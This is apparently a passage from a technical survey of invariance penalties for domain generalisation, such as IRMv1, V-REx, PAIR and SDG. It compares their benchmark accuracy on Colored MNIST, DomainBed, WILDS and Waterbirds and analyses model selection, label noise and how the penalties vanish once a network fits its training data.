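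IRMv1 and V-REx reached 69.6% accuracy when only the last layer was trained on a frozen ERM representation. This counts against the view that ERM already learns all the features a robust model needs, although last-layer experiments on other data sets support that view. The remedy also requires choosing the number of rounds. A third round lowered accuracy to about 73%, because the third network's features were weak and the final network had to use some of its capacity to represent them.

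### Adjusting the weights during training

Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR), from Chen and colleagues, keeps the penalties but does not use a fixed λ. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor improves on one objective without doing worse on another. Every predictor that minimises a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights is Pareto optimal, but some Pareto optimal predictors do not minimise any weighted sum.

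Three hypothetical predictors show how this can happen:

| Predictor | Average loss | Penalty | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 + λ |
| B | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.32 + 0.5λ |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

B is a compromise between A and C, since neither is better than B on both counts. But B beats A only when λ is above 0.24 and beats C only when λ is below 0.16, so no λ selects it. As λ rises past 0.2, the solution jumps from A to C.

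PAIR first trains with ERM alone, then switches to a solver that recomputes the weights on the objectives at every step. The user gives each objective a preference weight, and the solver moves the model towards the point where each objective multiplied by its preference weight gives the same number. Chen and colleagues use three objectives, the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty, with preference weights of 1, 10¹⁰ and 10¹². At an average loss of 0.5, equal products would require a V-REx penalty of 5 × 10⁻¹³, which no real network would reach. In effect, the preference weights give the penalties much higher priority than the loss, while the solver limits how much the loss can deteriorate.

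The preferences are still settings that someone has to choose. Chen and colleagues report that the results change little over a range of preferences, and that on a modified Colored MNIST an extensive search over fixed weights and pretraining lengths did no better than PAIR. The modified version uses the flip rates of Kamath and colleagues' counterexample. Average test accuracies over ten runs were:

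| Method | Colored MNIST | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |

PAIR improves on fixed weights by 3.4 and 2.1 points on the two data sets, but it beats V-REx alone by less than a point on both, which is within the variation between runs. The benefit of PAIR is therefore mostly that it can handle two penalties together without the loss of accuracy that fixed weights cause.

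Chen and colleagues also ran PAIR on six data sets from WILDS, a collection of tasks, including Camelyon17, with natural changes between domains. PAIR had the best average rank of the nine methods (2.17, compared with 4.00 for the same penalties at fixed weights and 4.50 for ERM), and it beat ERM on four of the six data sets. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, IRMv1 scored 8.2% and V-REx 7.5%, but the two penalties together at fixed weights scored 28.7%, almost the same as PAIR. Adding a second penalty is unlikely to undo harm done by the first, so the low scores probably reflect badly chosen values of λ.

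A solver that adapts the penalty weight can still miss the invariant predictor if the penalty itself is bad. In Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, the invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal for the training loss and the IRMv1 penalty, so no weighting of the two leads to it.

### Minimising the penalty only among the best fits

Sener and Koltun start from a different diagnosis. They used published WILDS results to compare ERM with CORAL, which penalises differences in feature covariance between domains. CORAL had the smaller gap between familiar and new domains on seven of nine data sets, but ERM scored better on new domains on seven of nine. The penalty reduced the gap, but it raised the error on familiar domains by a larger amount.

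They therefore reverse the roles of loss and penalty:

minimise P(f), subject to: f minimises the average training risk.

This is the limit as λ approaches zero from above, where the penalty only selects among predictors that minimise the training loss. The constrained IRM problem corresponds to infinite λ, and it minimises the training loss over only the predictors that the penalty allows.

Their algorithm, satisficing domain generalisation (SDG), applies the idea to each training step. Step t may deviate from the gradient of the average loss by at most D/√t, where D is a constant. Within that limit, the algorithm looks for the step that lowers the penalty most. Sener and Koltun prove that training still converges to a stationary point of the average loss, which is the best guarantee available for a network. In practice, the algorithm chooses at random, for each parameter, whether to follow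 the gradient or move the same distance in the opposite direction. The probabilities favour a lower penalty and agreement with the gradients of the individual domains, and agreement counts for more as training continues.

The resulting schedule reverses the one used for IRM and V-REx. The penalty has the most influence early in training, which ends as plain ERM.

SDG improved CORAL's score on new domains on each of seven WILDS data sets. CORAL alone beat ERM on one of them. With SDG, it beat ERM on five according to the table of results, but six according to the text. Sener and Koltun also applied SDG to V-REx on DomainBed, the benchmark suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 67.7%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. More than half of that gain came from DomainNet, where SDG mainly undid the harm from the penalty. V-REx scored 33.6% on that data set, compared with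 40.9% for ERM, and adding SDG raised its score to 41.8%.

The method needs a separate gradient for every domain in a batch, which raised the time per epoch on Camelyon17 from 19 to 72 minutes. Sener and Koltun ran fewer epochs to keep the total computing time equal.

The table gives test accuracy on Camelyon17 for all three remedies, with the standard deviation across seeds. The settings for the rich representation were chosen using data from the fifth hospital.

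| Remedy | Applied to | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich representation, frozen | ERM | 70.2 ± 8.7% | 78.6 ± 2.6% |
| Rich representation, frozen | V-REx | 69.1 ± 13.2% | 79.5 ± 2.7% |
| PAIR | IRMv1 and V-REx together | 67.0 ± 6.6% | 74.0 ± 7.0% |
| SDG | CORAL | 59.5 ± 7.7% | 75.2 ± 4.4% |

The highest scores come from changing the features, and ERM benefits almost as much as V-REx. Scores vary so much between seeds that the difference between PAIR and SDG is only weak evidence that either is better.

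### When the spurious feature lowers the training loss

Sener and Koltun's constraint assumes that at least one of the predictors with the lowest training loss also works on new domains. They acknowledge that the method makes no sense if the training domains contain a strong nuisance feature, because any model that ignores that feature will have a higher training loss. They argue that their benchmarks don't have this problem, since a single model could in principle solve all the domains.

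The assumption fails in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Each of the four inputs has exactly one best logit, so only the ERM solution satisfies the constraint, and the penalty cannot change which predictor is selected. That predictor has 10% accuracy in the test domain. The regression with two noise levels has the same problem, because pooled least squares has a single solution, which relies mostly on x₂.

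A large network can memorise the noisy labels, so it could reach zero training loss by using colour and memorising the exceptions, or by using shape and memorising more of them. Both networks satisfy the constraint and have zero risk in every domain, so V-REx cannot distinguish them. A penalty on the features, such as CORAL's, could still differ between the two.

The assumption is reasonable when the invariant features determine the label without error, as in the two-bit example from the section on the information bottleneck. Ahuja and colleagues' ideal problem, which minimises entropy while keeping the risk below a threshold, has the same form as Sener and Koltun's if the threshold is the lowest achievable risk. Raising the threshold could relax the constraint when labels are noisy, but someone would then have to choose the threshold instead of λ.

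### A sweep in which the penalty reached its target

The remedies above mostly address the optimisation difficulties that a large λ causes. A large λ can also do harm when training succeeds in reducing the penalty. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of a penalty on PACS, the collection of images in four styles. Their penalty, which is not one of the four compared here, measures how much the features of same-class images differ between pairs of training domains. They also trained a second classifier to identify the domain from the features. Guessing among the three domains would be right a third of the time.

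| λ | Remaining difference between domains | Accuracy in identifying the domain | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At λ = 10 the features reveal almost nothing about the domain, as intended, but the model is barely more accurate than random guessing among the seven classes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the penalty removed information about the label as well as the domain. The features may instead have become almost constant, which would also make the penalty small.

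The useful range of λ is narrow. Only λ = 0.01 improved test accuracy over no penalty, by 2.5 points on a single split of the data, and the largest value lowered it by 73 points. The size of the penalty would not have helped to identify the best value, because the difference between domains halved from λ = 0 to 0.001 without any change in test accuracy, then hardly moved between 0.001 and 1 while test accuracy rose and fell by several points. Vuong and colleagues swept the bottleneck weight on the same data set and found a similar drop in accuracy at large values.

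The same paper suggests that the best λ also depends on the number of domains. Nguyen and colleagues trained CORAL on rotated, coloured digits from 3 to 17 domains, keeping the total number of training images fixed. Test accuracy peaked at 72.0% with λ = 1 and was 69.4% with all 17 domains, while with λ = 500 it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. They did not report a run without the penalty, so the experiment does not show whether even the smallest λ helped.

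## What the benchmarks show

On Colored MNIST, IRM and V-REx are either about 50 percentage points more accurate than ERM or no more accurate, depending on how the experimenter chose the settings. The first column below contains results from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, *Gradient Starvation* and the information bottleneck paper by Ahuja and colleagues. For these results, researchers tuned the penalised methods on the test domain or reused settings that others had tuned there. The other columns contain results from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite, with settings chosen by validation on the training domains.

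| Method | Tuned on the test domain | DomainBed, reversed colours | DomainBed, average of three test domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17% to 24% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| IRMv1 | 67% | 10.2% | 52.0% |
| V-REx | 68.7% | 10.2% | 51.8% |
| SD | 68.4% | – | – |
| IB-ERM | 50.2% | – | – |
| IB-IRM | 67.7% | – | – |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.0% | – | – |

The average of about 52% obscures the difference between two easy test domains and one impossible one. DomainBed holds out each of three domains in turn, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 90% domain is held out, colour matches the label in 45% of the pooled training data, so colour is nearly useless and ERM learns shape. The same happens when the 80% domain is held out. ERM scores about 72% on both, close to the greyscale network, and no penalty is needed. Only the 10% domain, where the relationship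 between colour and label is reversed, could separate the methods, but all three rely on colour there.

The selected models follow colour because the selection rule maximises accuracy on held-out images from the two remaining domains, where colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape at most 75%. DomainBed draws λ for IRM between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. About two in five draws fall below 22, the point at which the exact two-bit solution switches from colour to shape as λ increases. A search with 20 draws will almost certainly include several of these, and the rule will select one of them over every setting that produced a model using shape.

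Good settings exist in that range. In the first version of DomainBed, from July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also selected models using data from the reversed domain itself. IRM reached 65.2% there and ERM 30.0%. So the penalty can remove the reliance on colour, but selecting models by their accuracy on the training domains disfavours the values of λ that remove it.

### How DomainBed compares methods

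The published version of DomainBed covers fourteen algorithms, including ERM, IRM and V-REx but not spectral decoupling or the information bottleneck. Its datasets are Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by six angles) and five sets of real images: VLCS, PACS, Terra Incognita (camera-trap pictures), OfficeHome (65 classes in four styles) and DomainNet (about 587,000 images in six styles).

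Every algorithm gets the same budget. For each test domain, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and λ, and it repeats the whole search three times. All the real-image experiments start from the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and use the same data augmentation. The study trained 58,000 models in total and compared three selection rules:

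- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain, and averages over the choice of domain.
- Test-domain validation uses held-out data from the test domain, but looks only at the final checkpoint of each run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

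Leave-one-domain-out validation does not work for choosing λ in V-REx on Colored MNIST, which has two training domains. Leaving one out leaves a single domain, and the variance of a single risk is zero. The V-REx penalty therefore vanishes during validation, so the score does not depend on λ.

The rule can also select models that learned nothing. Suppose the training domains are the ones with 80% and 10% colour agreement. A network trained on either one alone learns to rely on colour and gets only 10% or 20% accuracy on the other. A network that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both, so the rule selects it. This is probably why ERM's accuracy in the two easy test domains fell from about 73% to about 46% under this rule in the first version of the benchmark.

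The table gives the published accuracies under the other two rules.

| Data set | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | V-REx, training-domain validation | ERM, test-domain validation | IRM, test-domain validation | V-REx, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
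| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 77.6% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.9% | 86.7% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 66.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully tuned ERM matches the specialised methods. Their ERM averaged 81.9% on four data sets, while the best earlier published results on each averaged 81.6%. Part of ERM's score came from using a larger network than some earlier work had. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm in the suite gained over ERM.

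"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" states that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average under any model selection rule. Its results table contradicts this for leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. The claim holds for the other two rules, and the paper reports no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

Under training-domain validation, DomainNet accounts for all of V-REx's deficit and most of IRM's. Without it, the averages for ERM, IRM and V-REx all lie between 70.6% and 71.0%. This is partly a result of the design, because the search range includes values of λ so small that the methods behave like ERM, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, and the selection rule can pick them. The close averages are therefore weak evidence about how a strong penalty affects a photograph classifier.

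### Later comparisons

The newer tables mostly agree with DomainBed, but some of them reuse its scores and so don't independently confirm its results. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports the same PACS and VLCS scores for ERM, IRM and V-REx as the 2021 DomainBed paper, and credits them to it.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports different results, and its scores for IRM and V-REx are within a point of ERM's on three data sets. Its PACS scores are far lower than DomainBed's, probably because the main experiment did not fine-tune the whole pretrained network. With fine-tuning, ERM reached 95.1% and IRM 95.2% when photographs were the test domain. Nguyen and colleagues, whose sweep of λ on PACS is described in the previous section, list IRM 2.7 points below ERM. Most of that deficit comes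 from sketches, where IRM scored 71.1% and ERM 77.1%.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) tested IRM in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* on datasets with deliberate spurious correlations, including Spawrious, a set of artificial images of dogs in which the background predicts the breed in training but changes in the test domain.

| Source | Data | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* | PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
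| *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* | VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 73.6% |
| *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* | OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | PACS | 83.8% | 81.1% | – |
| Medina and colleagues | Colored MNIST | 33.0% | 65.1% | – |
| Medina and colleagues | Spawrious, easier task | 91.0% | 93.0% | – |
| Medina and colleagues | Spawrious, harder task | 77.4% | 64.7% | – |

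The large gain on Colored MNIST again depended on information that a practitioner may lack. Medina and colleagues chose when to stop training by the average of overall and worst-group accuracy, and computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious feature of each validation image. They also sampled equally from the domains for IRM but not for ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 84.4% for IRM and only 23.7% for ERM, with a spread of 21 points between ERM runs. Most of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because ERM runs that weighted the domains equally reached more than 80% in Qiao and Low (2024), *Understanding Domain Generalization*.

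There is less evidence on SD and the bottleneck. The closest comparable evidence for the bottleneck is from Vuong and colleagues (2025), who found that IB-IRM beat ERM on three of five image sets but did much worse on DomainNet. SD's best results on photographs are for worst-group accuracy on known spurious correlations, which DomainBed does not measure.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

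These tables could mean that the penalties do not work outside toy problems, or that using spurious features rarely lowers a model's score on these benchmarks. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed's data sets were not designed around spurious correlations. Moving from photographs to sketches, for example, removes colour and texture but doesn't make them indicate the wrong class.

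Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to test whether a benchmark can reveal reliance on spurious features. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the test domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and show that the pattern should disappear when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed the pattern.

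Colored MNIST shows how the test works. Take again the rule from the section on V-REx that follows colour for a random share t of the images and shape otherwise. If colour matches the label with probability c in the test domain, then

training accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10t

test accuracy = 0.75 + (c − 0.75)t.

At c = 0.1, using colour loses 6.5 points in the test domain for each point it gains in training. At c = 0.8, using colour still helps in the test domain, although colour is less reliable there than in training. Using a weakened spurious feature therefore lowers test accuracy only if that feature becomes less accurate than the invariant feature. Salaudeen gives a general version of this condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, in which the spurious correlation must reverse or lose enough of its signal relative to the noise.

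Averages can hide such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher training-domain accuracy tend to have lower test accuracy. They found coherent subsets like this, some larger than half the test set. Searching many images for a negative correlation can produce one partly by chance, so the size of these subsets is hard to interpret. Still, the result suggests that the harmful shifts exist in ordinary image data. A penalty could then correct as many errors on those images as it introduces on the rest, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

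ERM can also do well because the training domains' spurious correlations offset each other. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new domain, the baseline methods still did much worse on their worst test domain than on a typical one. When it matched 20% of the time, the gap was much smaller. With the original reversed domain held out, colour matches the label in 80% of the pooled training data in the first case and 63% in the second. Shape matches it in 75%, so adding the 20% domain makes shape the better predictor and reduces the reliance on colour, as the penalties are meant to do.

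Pretraining also makes the benchmark results harder to interpret. According to Yu (2024), *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, networks pretrained on ImageNet carry information about the test domains, most clearly when those domains resemble ImageNet. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) makes a similar point about CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. CLIP is accurate on the standard benchmarks without any training on them, possibly because its training data included similar images. If the pretrained model has effectively seen the test domain, the benchmark is a poor measure of how well any method copes with a new one.

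The penalties don't consistently beat ERM even on benchmarks with the kind of shift they were designed for. IRM gained two points on the easier Spawrious task and lost almost 13 on the harder one, which changes several backgrounds for several breeds at once. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Specialised methods clearly improved on ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance in the test domain, and even then they performed far worse than a model trained without the spurious feature. A lack of suitable benchmarks explains why ERM is hard to beat on PACS, but it doesn't explain these failures.

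### How much selection can explain

In DomainBed, selecting settings on the test domain gains IRM and V-REx about 15 points on Colored MNIST, compared with only 6 for ERM. On the other six data sets, ERM still has the highest average accuracy with test-domain validation, at 70.5%, compared with 68.4% for V-REx and 66.7% for IRM. This suggests that the difficulty of finding good settings is not the only reason IRM and V-REx fail to outperform ERM on those data sets.

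This comparison is limited because selection on the test domain considers only the final checkpoint of each run. IRM's score on VLCS falls from 78.5% to 76.9% under this rule. Each search also tries only 20 combinations of hyperparameters, so a method with two extra hyperparameters (λ and the time at which the full penalty starts) is less likely than ERM to find a good combination. But the six-dataset result makes it unlikely that poor selection alone hides a large benefit on real images.

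No rule for selecting checkpoints based on the training domains can be right for every test domain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove this with much the same argument that Ahuja and colleagues used for training methods. If two checkpoints disagree on an input, either one can be more accurate on a test domain made up of that input, depending on the input's label.

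They also measured how much a better checkpoint-selection rule improves results. Their 540 runs covered ERM, IRM, V-REx and two other methods on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, with 51 checkpoints per run. The new rule considers every checkpoint within half a point of the best validation accuracy and picks the one with the most trustworthy predicted probabilities on the training domains. They used PACS to choose the half-point tolerance and the two measures of trustworthiness, but they had not fixed how to combine the measures before testing the rule on the other 360 runs. On those runs, test accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5. The predicted probabilities improved more reliably. The rule chose only among checkpoints of the same run, so it could not correct a bad λ.

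Another way to avoid picking one checkpoint is to average the network's weights over a stretch of training, as SWAD does. Researchers still have to choose the penalty weight.

A selection rule could also choose the model with the lowest validation loss plus a multiple of its validation penalty. On Colored MNIST, a large enough multiple would favour models that use shape. But like λ, that multiple has to be chosen without seeing the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because choosing a rule means making an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

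### Label noise

Qiao and Low asked under which conditions the penalties should beat ERM at all, and their answer involves memorisation. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share γ of n training examples, and random noise then flips a share η of the labels. A large network can fit all the data in two ways:

- Using the invariant feature, it has to memorise the flipped examples, which number ηn.
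- Using the spurious feature, it has to memorise every example on which that feature disagrees with the given label, which number [(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]n.

A model that relies on the spurious feature must memorise (1 − γ)(1 − 2η)n more examples than one that relies on the invariant feature, where γ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the clean label, η is the share of labels that are wrong, and n is the number of training examples. At γ = 0.85, this is an extra 15% of the data when the labels are clean, but only 7.5% when a quarter of them are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the advantage of learning the invariant feature. Qiao and Low prove a version of this for linear models with more input dimensions than examples. Gradient descent favours small weights, so the model relies on the spurious feature if that feature needs small enough weights, compared with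 the invariant one, to offset the extra memorisation.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, ERM classified the exceptions to the spurious correlation almost perfectly when the labels were clean, but less accurately as label noise increased. More training data reduced this drop in accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a related pattern on a version of Colored MNIST. With little label noise, models that were more accurate in training were also more accurate in the test domain. With more noise, this relation reversed unless training stopped before the model had fitted the noisy labels.

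IRMv1 and V-REx resist this memorisation. For a single example with label 1 and logit φ, the gradient of the IRMv1 objective is the ERM gradient multiplied by

1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − 1],

where σ is the sigmoid function. When this factor is negative, training lowers the logit instead of raising it, which makes fitting a noisy example harder. At λ = 100, it is negative for logits between about 0.01 and 1.26. Above that range it is positive again, because the penalty on one example shrinks as its loss approaches zero. The penalty is therefore a barrier to memorisation, not a ceiling on confidence, and a network that gets past the barrier meets no further resistance.

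On Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive when there was almost no label noise, but IRM and V-REx were clearly better as the noise grew. Qiao and Low then extended training from 5,000 to 20,000 steps with 25% noise. ERM memorised the noisy labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties largely did not, even though a network that had memorised every label would have had zero penalty.

The advantage did not carry over to real images. Qiao and Low selected models using validation data from the test distribution, so poor model selection cannot explain this. The Waterbirds rows below give worst-group accuracy. One version of Waterbirds treats each of the four combinations of bird and background as a domain, and the other mixes them into two domains.

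| Data | Label noise | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, four domains | 0% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds, four domains | 10% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds, two mixed domains | 0% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds, two mixed domains | 10% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| OfficeHome | 10% | 62.2% | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| PACS | 25% | 74.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The only sizeable gain is V-REx's two points on the mixed version of Waterbirds with noise, and results on CelebA were just as uneven. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need so few training steps that they hardly memorise noisy labels, so the penalties would have little memorisation to prevent. They also note that the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than two points between the two mixed domains, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. The λ that V-REx and IRMv1 need grows with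 the inverse square of that difference, so these domains would need a λ at least 25 times as large as Colored MNIST does.

### Degrees of shift

A benchmark usually has one fixed test domain for each kind of shift, and the ranking of the methods can depend on how far that domain is from the training domains. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested this by adding random noise to MNIST digits, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.8 in ten steps (pixel values run from 0 to 1). They trained ERM and more than 20 other methods on clean images and images at the first noise level (0.08), using a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

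The table is one of the few that include IRM, V-REx, SD and IB-IRM together. For each method, it gives the average accuracy of the three models, out of 20, that did best at a noise level of 0.32.

| Method | Small network, noise 0.32 | Small network, noise 0.48 | ResNet-50, noise 0.32 | ResNet-50, noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 54.8% |
| IRM | 78.7% | 38.0% | 95.7% | 56.6% |
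| V-REx | 90.1% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| SD | 81.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 76.5% |
| IB-IRM | 86.1% | 54.6% | 91.0% | 30.1% |

V-REx is 27 points better than ERM at the higher noise level with the small network, but 37 points worse with the ResNet-50. IB-IRM is also better than ERM with the small network and worse with the ResNet-50. SD is ahead of ERM in all four columns, but its lead is only 0.4 points on the ResNet-50 at a noise level of 0.32. Someone who tested only that setting would conclude that SD makes no difference, although its lead is almost 22 points two noise levels further on.

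The models in the table were selected for their accuracy on one of the test domains, so the figures show what each method can reach rather than what a practitioner would get. Pixel noise leaves the relation between image and label unchanged, so this tests covariate shift, which the IRM constraint does not address. The large differences between the two networks may partly come from the choice of λ, since the same search range can suit one network but not the other.

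Robustness to a strong shift does not guarantee robustness to a mild one. ERM models trained on clean and very noisy images also did well at the noise levels in between. But training on upright and strongly rotated digits could lower accuracy on slightly rotated ones, compared with training on upright digits alone.

Large pretrained models had the same weakness. Li, Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features, without any of the penalties, and compared it with networks trained from scratch. CLIP and these networks recognised clean digits about equally well, but at the first noise level the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind. The researchers suspect this is because such noise is rare in CLIP's training data. Rotation is a more familiar kind of change, and CLIP was only slightly worse than the other networks on mildly rotated digits and much better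 on strongly rotated ones.

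## Where the common form breaks down

IRMv1 and V-REx compare domains through the training loss. Once a network fits every training example (interpolation), the loss is close to zero in every domain, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Memorisation on Colored MNIST showed this in practice, and a few lines of algebra show that it holds for any data set.

### Zero loss, zero penalty

Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least k, where k ≥ 1, and the loss is cross-entropy. Then:

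- The loss on each example is at most e⁻ᵏ, so every domain's risk lies between 0 and e⁻ᵏ.
- Numbers in an interval of that length have a variance of at most e⁻²ᵏ/4, which bounds the V-REx penalty.
- Rescaling the output changes an example's loss at a rate of at most k·e⁻ᵏ, so the IRMv1 penalty is at most k²e⁻²ᵏ.
- The squared logit is at least k² on every example, so the SD penalty is at least k²/2.
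- With two equally common classes, the average logits of the classes are at least 2k apart, so the variance of the logit is at least k².

| Smallest margin k | V-REx, at most | IRMv1, at most | SD, at least | Variance of the logit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 | 100 |

These bounds hold whether the network uses shape, colour or memorised pixels. At a margin of 10, the weighted IRMv1 penalty is at most 0.02, even with the λ of 91,257 from the original IRM experiment. The V-REx penalty also has less influence on training as the risks approach zero, because the domain weights in its gradient step approach ERM's equal weights.

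The original IRM constraint has the same weakness, since any classifier with zero risk in every training domain satisfies it. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* proves this and also tracks the IRM penalty on Colored MNIST during training with ERM alone. The penalty rose as the network learned colour, the spurious feature, and later fell to almost zero, but 60% to 70% of the test predictions still depended on colour. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with less training data.

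The same problem occurs in fairness research. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) studies MinDiff, a penalty on differences between groups, and describes an "illusion of fairness" in models with zero training loss. Any penalty based on differences in errors falls to zero because the model makes no errors on the training data. Demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives each group a positive prediction, stays active because it depends on the outputs, not on whether they are correct. SD and the variance penalty stay active for the same reason, though they don't compare domains.

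### When fitting the data rules out invariance

When the penalty vanishes for interpolating models, a better criterion for choosing among them cannot always find an invariant one. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald et al., 2022) proves that in a simple linear problem, every learning rule that interpolates, even with a very small margin, fails to be invariant. An algorithm that does not interpolate succeeds on the same problem.

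A small calculation shows how the conflict can arise. Let each input be

x = y·u + θₑ·y·v + z,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is an invariant direction, v is a spurious direction and z is noise. The strength θₑ of the spurious feature is 1 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second. Gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, produces a weighted sum of the training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. If the noise vectors are orthogonal to each other and to u and v, and each has squared length D, then training example i has the margin

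‖u‖²·A + θₑ‖v‖²·B + D·αᵢ, with A = Σ αⱼ and B = Σ θⱼαⱼ.

The last term is memorisation, since each example's own noise helps to predict its label. Ignoring v requires B = 0, so the weights in the first domain must add up to −A. If that domain has n examples, at least one has a weight of −A/n or less, and its margin is at most A·(‖u‖² − D/n). A must be positive for the model to predict correctly from u, so if D is larger than n‖u‖², this margin is negative and a classifier that ignores v must get at least one training example wrong.

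For example, take 100 training examples per domain and 20,000 inputs, each with noise of variance 0.01, so that D is about 200. Let u have length 1 and v length 2. Giving each example the weight −1 in the first domain and 2 in the second cancels v. The resulting classifier is right on about 99.9% of new examples for any θ, but it misclassifies nearly all the training examples in the first domain. Equal weights give a classifier that fits all 200 training examples but is wrong on almost every example in a domain with θ = −1.

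This is consistent with the result of Puli and colleagues, in which SD fitted all the training data and still ignored the spurious feature. Their problem had fewer input dimensions than examples, so the model could not use noise to memorise individual examples.

Wald and colleagues avoid the conflict by training in two phases. They first fit a separate linear classifier to each of two domains. They then combine the classifiers using two weights, which they choose on held-out data under an invariance constraint. In the example above, the right weights are −1 and 2. Because the first classifier has memorised the noise in its own domain's training data, those data would make it look too good there. Held-out data do not have this bias, and two weights are too few to memorise a new set of examples. In the paper's simulations, IRMv1, V-REx, group DRO and two methods that match features across domains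 all fell to roughly ERM's performance.

### Remedies inside the network

Other remedies are meant to stop the network from memorising. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that group DRO fails in large networks because the worst group's training loss vanishes along with the average, which is the same reason V-REx fails. Unusually strong weight decay or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The fairness study of MinDiff also considered these two remedies and flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level.

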